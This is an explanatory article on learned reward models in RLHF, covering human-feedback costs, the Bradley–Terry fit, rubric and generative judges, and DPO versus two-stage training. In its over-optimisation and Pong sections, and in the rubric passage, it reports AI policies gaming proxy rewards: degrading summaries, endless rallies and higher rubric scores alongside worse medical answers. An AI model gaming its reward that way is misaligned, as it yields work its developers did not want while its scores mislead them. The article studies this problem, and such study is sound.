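# Learned reward models: separating the objective from the training of the agent, and when the learned reward is good enough

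## Why the true objective is too expensive to train on directly

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another AI system, so that a person doesn't have to judge every attempt during training. Developers fit it to a limited set of human judgments, then use its scores as the training signal for the other system. With language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this two-stage version as the standard framework for aligning language models with human preferences. Developers use a separate reward model mainly because human judgment is slow and training needs an enormous amount of it.

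### Training a model to write summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that convey the post faithfully to a reader who cannot see it, and they used their own judgment as the standard. The true objective is what the designers want, which here is summaries that the researchers would judge to be good.

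In reinforcement learning, an agent makes attempts, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more probable. The policy is the agent viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. When a language model is trained to summarize posts, the post is the situation and the finished summary is the action. In each round of training, the policy produces a batch of summaries, each summary receives a reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of the summaries that scored well. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. This starting model is the reference policy, the baseline for measuring any improvement.

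Training moves the policy away from the reference policy, and the KL divergence measures how far. For each summary the trained policy might write, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the summaries the trained policy actually writes. The unit is the nat. Imagine a post with only two possible summaries, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

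KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the reference policy chooses equally between two outcomes, A and B, a policy that always writes A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this case. Large divergences require the trained policy to often do something the reference policy rarely did. If the reference policy wrote A only 1% of the time and the trained policy writes it 99% of the time, the divergence is 4.5 nats.

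A developer can also use a reward with no further training of the policy. Draw N summaries from the reference policy, score them all and keep the best: this is best-of-N. Its divergence has a neat formula. Let u be the share of the reference policy's summaries that score below a given one. A single draw has density 1 at every u, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

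KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the reference policy, best-of-64 has 3.2, and best-of-512 has only 5.2. The final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning were at 14 and 18 nats. Reaching 18 with best-of-N would take roughly 180 million samples per post. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a policy much further from the reference than any practical amount of sampling could, for better or worse. To limit this movement, they subtracted a penalty from each summary's reward, equal on average to 0.05 times the KL divergence.

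### The bill for judging every attempt

The most faithful reward would come from a person who reads the post and the summary and gives a verdict on every attempt. Stiennon and colleagues trained each of their main policies on one million attempts. At one minute per verdict, judging a single training run would take one person about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. At the same speed, ten thousand comparisons, in which the judge picks the better of two summaries, would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work.

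One minute per comparison is also optimistic. The project spent "thousands of labeler hours" collecting 64,832 comparisons. Even if that means only two thousand hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, and a million would take about 31,000 hours. The labellers had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which is slow but catches ambiguities that a quick reading misses.

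Reinforcement learning needs many attempts partly because each one yields little information. A whole summary gets a single score, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Many current algorithms compare each response with others to the same prompt, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, samples 4,096 to 8,192 responses per step because larger batches make that comparison less noisy. The attempts also have to be fresh, because the policy changes during training and may no longer write the summaries that were judged earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) lists a run on a small model with 1,000 steps of 4,096 attempts, or about 4.1 million, and another on an even smaller model with 49 million. If people had to judge the 4.1 million, a hundred judges each marking one attempt per minute would need about 41 minutes for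 every step, and training would have to wait for them.

Collecting enough human judgments becomes impractical for harder work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. A million such comparisons would take one person about five hundred working years.

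Mathematics and programming largely avoid this problem, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents such a verifier as a replacement for the reward model, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as its main case. However, DeepSeek-R1's developers returned to supervised and preference-based training in the final stages to improve the model's language. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that open-ended writing has no such verifier. For such tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the result depend strongly on the quality of the judging model.

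Having a language model judge every attempt would be affordable. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55 in labour. A machine-labelled pair of summaries cost them about two cents, including generating the text. At those rates, a million verdicts would cost around $20,000 instead of well over a million dollars. But the model's verdict is a proxy reward, a score that training optimises in place of what the designers want. As with any reward model, somebody still has to find out whether it tracks the true objective well enough to train on. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with their experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite the small gap, they do not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

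### Why a formula is a poor substitute

The older way to avoid training on the true objective was to write the reward as a formula. For summaries, the usual formula was ROUGE, a family of scores that take very little computation and measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on news articles with one ROUGE score as the reward, and that score rose from 35.49 to 39.08. Human raters then judged summaries of 100 articles, with five raters per summary. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10, and relevance fell from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary, of an article about a Formula 1 race, trailed off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but still scored higher on word overlap than the earlier, readable summary of the same article.

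When the researchers blended the ROUGE reward with ordinary imitation of human summaries, readability rose to 7.04, above the starting point. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why ROUGE failed as the sole target. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each individual attempt, but ROUGE correlates well with human judgment only when averaged over a system's whole output. On 2,500 individual summaries with human ratings, it could hardly pick out the ones people liked. Stiennon and colleagues also found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback.

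A better formula is hard to write because people who know what a good summary is cannot fully explain what makes it good. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers six qualities to look for, including accuracy, clarity and brevity, but told them there were no hard rules for trading one off against another. The labellers were expected to learn this through practice.

Hand-written rewards go wrong in far simpler settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 experts in reinforcement learning a toy world of a few squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many time steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly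 from what they intended. They tended to treat the numbers as grades for how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. For instance, if "hungry but not thirsty" earns at least as much as either fed state, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### Learning the objective first

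People can recognise a good summary, but they cannot write down the rule they use, and there are too many attempts for them to judge every one. In a short note called *Reward engineering*, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the OpenAI summarisation paper, proposed training a learner to predict human judgments and using the predictions in place of real feedback. He presented this as one case of a wider pattern in machine learning, in which a learned proxy replaces an objective that is hard to optimise.

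*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) turned the idea into a research problem. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody will do that after every training run. Drawing on an informal essay by Christiano, one of its co-authors, the paper frames this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. A developer could train only on the attempts with known rewards, but learning would generally be very slow. It is better to fit a model to those attempts and use it to estimate the rewards of the others, giving the estimates less weight than the known rewards.

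*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this into a general programme of learning what to achieve from a user's feedback, then training a policy to achieve it. Researchers had already inferred rewards from demonstrations, numerical scores and preferences between behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) had taught agents Atari games and simulated robot movement with feedback on under 1% of their interactions. The 2018 paper stated that the approach assumes a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues did not promise that either assumption would hold at scale, and they left aside the question of whose intentions the agent should serve.

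### What "sufficient" means

Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward always exists if acceptable behaviour is possible, because one could reward the agent if and only if everything it has done so far is acceptable. The argument is correct but not much help in practice, because a developer has to learn such a reward from a finite number of judgments and so needs to know how good the learned version must be.

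An imperfect reward model is sufficient if training against it, up to a stated stopping point, produces a policy that is better than the reference policy by the true objective. The definition includes the stopping point because the same reward model can be sufficient at one stopping point and insufficient at another. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true objective starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

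A policy can meet this modest standard and still perform much worse than a better reward model would have allowed. An average improvement can also hide rare disasters, which matter little for Reddit summaries but a great deal for an assistant that sends emails in its user's name.

A reward model is sufficient only if four links hold between the true objective and the finished policy. First, the judgments must reflect the objective. In the summarisation project, the objective was the researchers' opinion, but hired labellers made most of the comparisons. If the labellers share a taste that the researchers do not, more comparisons from them will only make the model match that taste more closely.

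The data must also determine the reward well enough. If the better summary in every pair were also the longer one, a rule that scores length would fit the comparisons just as well as one that scores quality.

The reward model must also be accurate on the summaries the trained policy writes. Its training data contain summaries from earlier policies, and a policy 18 nats from its starting point may write very different ones. This difference is called distribution shift. Leike and colleagues warn that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. The shift is less dangerous when the training data have good coverage, meaning they already include the kinds of summary the trained policy will produce.

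Finally, training must stop in time. Stopping early can make up for weakness elsewhere, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy mostly writes summaries of a kind the reward model has seen. But the developer cannot use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the summaries have begun to get worse. That decision takes more of the expensive human judgments that the reward model was meant to save.

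## How a reward model stands in for most of the judging

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave the first large-scale demonstration of a reward model doing most of the judging. In one experiment, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having a person watch about 900 pairs of short video clips and pick the better clip in each pair. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the judging took less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but it produced a much less elegant flip.

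### One round of training

The policy begins by acting at random. A program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds, chooses pairs of clips and shows each pair to a person. The person says which clip is better, that the two tie, or that they can't tell. The researchers discard the "can't tell" answers and store the others as preference data. Supervised learning then adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn a high total score. The improved policy does things that the first clips didn't show, so the program cuts new clips and the cycle repeats.

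In the 2017 system, all of this ran at the same time. The reward changed while the policy trained on it, so the researchers picked reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with such changes.

Developers train language models in much the same cycle. Each pair is two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model usually scores the finished response instead of every moment of behaviour. Developers tend to collect the comparisons in a few large batches. Some methods leave out the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

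### From a choice to a reward

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Reinforcement learning needs a number, though, and the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each behaviour has some reward R and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

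P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

The probability for A is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win. For the robots, R was the sum of the predicted rewards at each time step of the clip, so the model could learn the reward for each step from judgments of whole clips.

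To fit the model, the algorithm minimises the logistic loss. For one comparison this is

loss = −ln P(the clip the person chose beats the other one),

and the total is the sum over all comparisons. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

Here is one update with a toy reward model that has only two weights. It scores a clip as 0.2 times the robot's rotation, in turns, plus 1.0 times the height of its jump, in metres. In clip A the robot makes 0.6 of a turn and rises 0.5 metres. In clip B it makes 0.1 of a turn and rises 1 metre. The model gives A a score of 0.62 and B a score of 1.02, but the person wants backflips and chooses A. The model had given that choice a probability of

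P = 1 / (1 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.40,

so the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.91. Gradient descent, the standard method for reducing a loss step by step, changes each weight by

learning rate × (1 − P) × (A's measurement − B's measurement).

With a learning rate of 1, the weight on rotation rises by 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 to 0.50, and the weight on height falls by the same amount to 0.70. Clip A now scores 0.65 and clip B 0.75. The probability of the person's choice rises to 0.47, and the loss drops to 0.74.

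The model still ranks the two clips in the wrong order, and fixing that will take more comparisons. But the new weights apply to every clip the robot will produce, including those nobody watches, so a single judgment, right or wrong, affects millions of rewards. The same rule updates the thousands or billions of weights in a real reward model. The factor (1 − P) makes the update larger when the model gave the person's choice a low probability. If the model had already given that choice a probability of 95%, the update would have been a twelfth as large.

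The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy.

The researchers also changed the formula to allow for careless answers. The plain Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person will almost never choose the worse clip when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This probability can't fall below 5%, so one slip adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, however obvious the right answer was.

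### The 2017 results

The main experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never received the real reward, and the researchers blacked out the score display in the games so that the reward model couldn't read it. Contractors, who knew nothing about the algorithm, received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. Each task needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. For two robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of the contractors.

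For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the real reward and others on synthetic labels, made by a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward. On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the real reward, though results varied more from run to run. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

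Atari was harder. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game. With synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 labels, and approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched it. Human labels usually did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, often matching a run with 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained by people could not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained by people beat the one trained on the real score, which had to discover overtaking by chance, while people rewarded any progress towards it.

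Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels mean little. The broader finding is that a few hours of quick judgments could replace most of a reward signal otherwise needed at every step, and it is more secure because it holds across many tasks. Costs were also low, at about $25 of computing to train an Atari agent and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage.

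With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robotics agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward, even though the labels contain no information that the real reward lacks. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success as well as success itself. One conference reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues added that the cause might be differences in the scale of the rewards or in a training setting that encourages exploration. Whatever the cause, a learned reward can be a better training signal than the true objective without being an accurate copy of it.

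The more interesting tests had no existing reward to compare with. Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. They made the comparisons themselves. The driving agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars much of the time, but changes in the background confused it.

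Published accounts differ on how much of the behaviour people judged. The abstract of the paper puts it at under 1% of the agent's interactions, both in the preprint and in the conference PDF. The abstract on the conference website, by contrast, has Christiano and colleagues giving feedback on "about 0.1%", and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, use the same figure. None of them defines the share, but the paper's appendix contains enough detail to work it out for Atari. People saw 5,500 pairs of clips, each clip lasted 25 time steps, and training ran for 50 million steps:

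5,500 × 2 × 25 / 50,000,000 = 0.55%.

For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of footage out of 70 hours, or about 1.1%. The 0.1% figure best matches the reduction of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude" given in the paper's conclusion, and is probably that estimate written as a percentage. The share is much smaller when measured in judgments instead of footage, at one judgment for every 9,000 steps of Atari play.

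### What happens when the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the reward model got no new information as the policy changed, and the method performed poorly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

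In their 2017 post, Leike and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations the comparisons didn't cover, and some of its estimates are too high. The agent then learns whatever behaviour earns those overestimates. Human error cannot have been the cause, because these tests used synthetic labels that always matched the real reward.

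Even with this failure, the learned reward might pass a modest test of being good enough. An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point, so an agent that rallies forever gets a better real score than it did before training, though it isn't what anybody wanted from a Pong player. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented the problem here, but it required people to be available for as long as the policy was changing.

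### Choosing which pairs to label

When people can judge only half a percent of the behaviour, the choice of what to show them matters. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips by uncertainty, which they measured by how much the predictions of three reward models differed. They trained each model on a different random resample of the comparisons and averaged the models' outputs to get the reward. To choose the next pairs, a program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed from the agent's recent behaviour and selected those for which the predictions differed most. If the models gave clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the pair went to a person. If all three gave it a 50% chance, the pair was a poor candidate, because the predictions matched even though the outcome was uncertain.

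This did not reliably help, and on some tasks the agents did better when the researchers picked pairs at random. The researchers called their method a crude approximation and said a better one would estimate how valuable each answer would be.

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, work out what that value depends on in a simpler setting. In each round a learner takes an action, gets a cheap measurement for free, and then decides whether to pay for the real outcome. It can afford only a limited number of payments. To compare two policies with the least error, the learner should pay with a probability proportional to

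decision relevance × remaining uncertainty.

Decision relevance is how much the outcome would help distinguish competing policies. It is zero when the policies would have acted the same way, and then the outcome isn't worth obtaining, however uncertain it is. In simulations, a method that used both uncertainty and decision relevance lost less reward than versions that used only one.

That suggests why choosing clips by disagreement alone can waste labels. Suppose two clips show the robot lying on the floor in different unusual positions. The three reward models may disagree strongly about which is better, but a good policy will spend little time in either position. However, Lee and Kosorok studied single outcomes, not pairs of clips or responses, so their result applies to preference data only by analogy.

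The timing of the comparisons also matters. For Atari, the researchers collected the first 500 comparisons from an untrained agent, then gradually slowed to about a tenth of the initial rate by the end of training. They also fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 comparisons, because older ones would have outweighed those that showed the agent's current behavior.

### The forms reward models take now

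The reward model for Atari was a small neural network that took in four frames of the game and produced one number. Many reward models for text still produce a single number, and these are called scalar reward models. To build one, a developer takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score, and fits it with the logistic loss. A scalar reward model is fast, but its output includes no reason for the score.

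A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. The one in *EnGRICH* (2026) reads a task and two responses, writes a critique and ends with a choice. A bad critique can still end in the right choice, so *EnGRICH* trains the model on a score for the critique as well as on the choice. One model, without access to the human preference, lists one to five decisive points that a good critique should address. Another model, which stays fixed, reads the critique with its final choice removed and marks how it handles each point, and a program turns those marks into a score. The reward model can then use the marks to revise its critique and choose again. Generating all this text takes extra computation, which is worthwhile only if it makes the verdicts more accurate.

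The judge can also work from a written rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Essential criteria have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and pitfalls a negative weight. For a medical question about stones in the tube between kidney and bladder, the essential criteria include naming a particular type of CT scan as the most sensitive test, and the important ones include explaining that the scan detects stones of different sizes and compositions.

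The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total positive weight. For example, a short rubric might give weights of 5 for naming the scan, 3 for explaining it, 1 for stating the final answer in the expected form, and −2 for failing to identify the correct option. A response that names the scan and states the right option but explains nothing scores (5 + 1)/9 = 0.67. A response that names and explains the scan but never picks an option also scores (5 + 3 − 2)/9 = 0.67.

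Ties like this can stop the policy from learning. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If they all get the same score, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring responses one at a time limits how finely a judge can separate them, so it has the judge compare pairs instead.

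A rubric-based reward is easier to inspect than a bare number, because a developer can read which criteria a response met. But that doesn't make it safe to optimise. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a medical model on a rubric raised its rubric coverage by 5.5 points, while its score on physicians' own criteria fell by 28.1.

Judging with a rubric can be very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run of 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt. A small Gemini model judged all 12,800 responses for about $12, or less than a tenth of a cent each, which is far less than a human comparison costs. The run still relied on human work, since experts had curated around 3,000 criteria for the 402 prompts in the data.

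The judge may need training too, because smaller language models often make mistakes with long instructions and structured output. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models apply the same rubric to sample responses and takes the median of their scores for each criterion. The smaller judge is then rewarded for matching those medians and for formatting its output correctly. Taking the median limits the effect of one model's outlying score, but if most of the models make the same mistake, the judge learns it too.

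### What current systems use where no program can check the answer

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Rubrics can also improve the reward when a program can check the answer, for example by penalising spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong check would accept. Recent technical reports from Chinese developers show how the mix of rewards has changed.

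*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the company Z.ai, describes training a model to follow instructions using fixed rules where possible, a trained reward model, and a second model that writes critiques. For general quality, the developers used both human and AI feedback. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the model's successor, which was still trained with a mix of rules, outcome reward models, which score the finished response, and generative reward models. The developers reason that each has different weaknesses. Rules, for example, are precise but cover only what a rule can express. People also still supply part of the target directly, through high-quality written responses that the developers added because training only on model-generated text tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

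DeepSeek went further and stopped using scalar reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, it prepares training data with rubrics and has a generative reward model judge the responses. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its ability to write and to judge responses together. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in this way and then trains the final model to imitate them. The report states that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and produces "highly robust scoring", but it offers no comparison with a separate judge alongside that claim.

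*DRACO* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. In its test, the policy under training redid the judging that GPT-5.4 had done during a training run, including 60,689 verdicts on individual criteria. The policy applied a given rubric fairly well but was too lenient. It was much worse at writing criteria, reproducing only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's. When merging candidate criteria into a final list, it kept 15.3 per group of responses, while GPT-5.4 kept 6.3. Every response already met the extra criteria, so they didn't help tell good responses from bad.

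This test probably understates what DeepSeek's judge can do, because DeepSeek trains its model to judge, while the policy in *DRACO* answered in a single call without reasoning first. But the policy in *DRACO* started from material that GPT-5.4 had produced. If it had judged the whole run alone, it would have been merging its own weak criteria, and doing so poorly, so the result could have been worse.

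## Whether the objective needs a model of its own

Developers train a reward model on preference data, so it cannot hold more information about the true objective than the data do. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Scoring new responses with the reward model adds no information either, because every score derives from the same comparisons. The reward model also draws on what its underlying language model learned earlier, but the policy usually starts from the same language model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why anyone should train a reward model first instead of training the policy directly on the comparisons.

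The objection applies only when the set of comparisons is fixed. It doesn't apply when new judgments keep arriving during training, as they did for Christiano and colleagues. Comparisons for language models typically arrive in large batches, and the objection applies in full between batches.

### Deriving a method with no separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each prompt, find the policy that maximises

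average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The goal is then to maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where Σ means adding up over all possible responses. Now build a new policy, π\*, by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

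π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the goal turns the goal into

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*).

The quantity β ln Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

If the reference policy writes summaries A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1, the best policy with β = 0.5 writes A 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes B about once in 22,000 attempts.

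Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it adds up over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards:

r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Read this way, any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best policy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

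P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The developer can now fit the policy to the comparisons with the logistic loss, as if it were a reward model. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. In the example with β = 0.5, the policy that writes A 88% of the time has d = 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1, which recovers the original reward gap. Training needs no second network and no fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for every reward function some policy implies the same preferences.

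In the DPO paper's tests, DPO did somewhat better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. However, some of the PPO baselines look weak. On a task of writing positive film reviews, DPO beat PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward, so a poor reward model can't have been why PPO lost. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a public PPO-trained model to beat a small language model that had no preference training.

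### Two routes that should end at the same policy

But later comparisons mostly favored two-stage training, with a reward model first and the policy second, over direct training on a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source studies with this result, and prove that under ideal conditions two-stage training should have no advantage.

The proof assumes that the reward model can express exactly the reward functions that the available policies imply, and that each stage of training reaches its optimum. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so both give the same reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward, which is the policy that direct training already found. If training penalises departure from the reference policy, the proof also assumes that the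 network can represent the best-fitting policies. The result holds even when comparisons are few and their coverage is poor.

To find out which assumption fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues made the two routes as similar as they could. They used Reddit summaries and Pythia, a family of small open language models. The policy and the reward model started from the same imitation-trained model and learned from the same human comparisons, and the reward model had just one extra layer to output a score. Both routes also used DPO's loss. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

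| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the reference policy) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the comparisons | 52.2% | not reported |
| Two-stage, starting from the reference policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Two-stage training from the reference policy won by about six points at both sizes, using the same number of training steps as one pass of DPO. A win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about two points, so a gap that appears at both sizes is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.4-point difference between the two-stage versions of the larger model is too small to mean much.

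### Explanations that don't account for the gap

Fresh samples from the policy in training contain no new human judgments, because their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons. Swamy and colleagues raise this point, the information objection, against the common view that such samples are valuable in themselves because they come from that policy.

Fresh samples might still make the search for a good policy easier, just as filling in more squares of a sudoku helps a person solve it even if the original squares already determine the answer. If that were the reason, more such samples should help more. The researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries for the reward model to rank. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

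Another possible explanation for the advantage of two-stage training is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, so the researchers built a narrower dataset using only summaries from the reference policy, with GPT-4o as the judge. A smaller advantage on this dataset would have supported the explanation, but DPO alone reached 56.8%, and adding a two-stage round raised this to 65.2%.

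Direct training may also be worse at keeping the policy near the reference policy. Earlier theoretical work had shown that it needs wider data coverage to do this, and Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But the gap remained in their experiments even though both routes used the same kind of penalty. They also point to methods with no explicit penalty that perform well on several benchmarks.

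Swamy and colleagues did not rule out the idea that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They compared an ordinary reward model with two others whose score came from a policy's word probabilities: DPO's implied reward, and a version without the reference policy. On held-out human comparisons, the smaller ordinary model scored 0.593 for likelihood, where guessing would score 0.5. The version without the reference policy scored 0.567 and DPO's implied reward 0.526. The three ranked in the same order when they selected the best of up to 25 summaries. But unfamiliar responses can't be the root cause of the difference, because the ordinary model was already better on the held-out comparisons, which resembled the training data.

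### When judging is simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for judging responses can be simpler to learn than a rule for producing them. In their example of a maze, a reward model has to learn only that a path should reach the goal without going through a wall, and it can learn this from comparisons between all sorts of paths. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every square, so the comparisons must determine the right direction at each one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, so the same comparisons may be enough to learn the reward but too few to learn the policy. Reinforcement learning can then derive the policy from the reward, which takes computation but no further human judgments.

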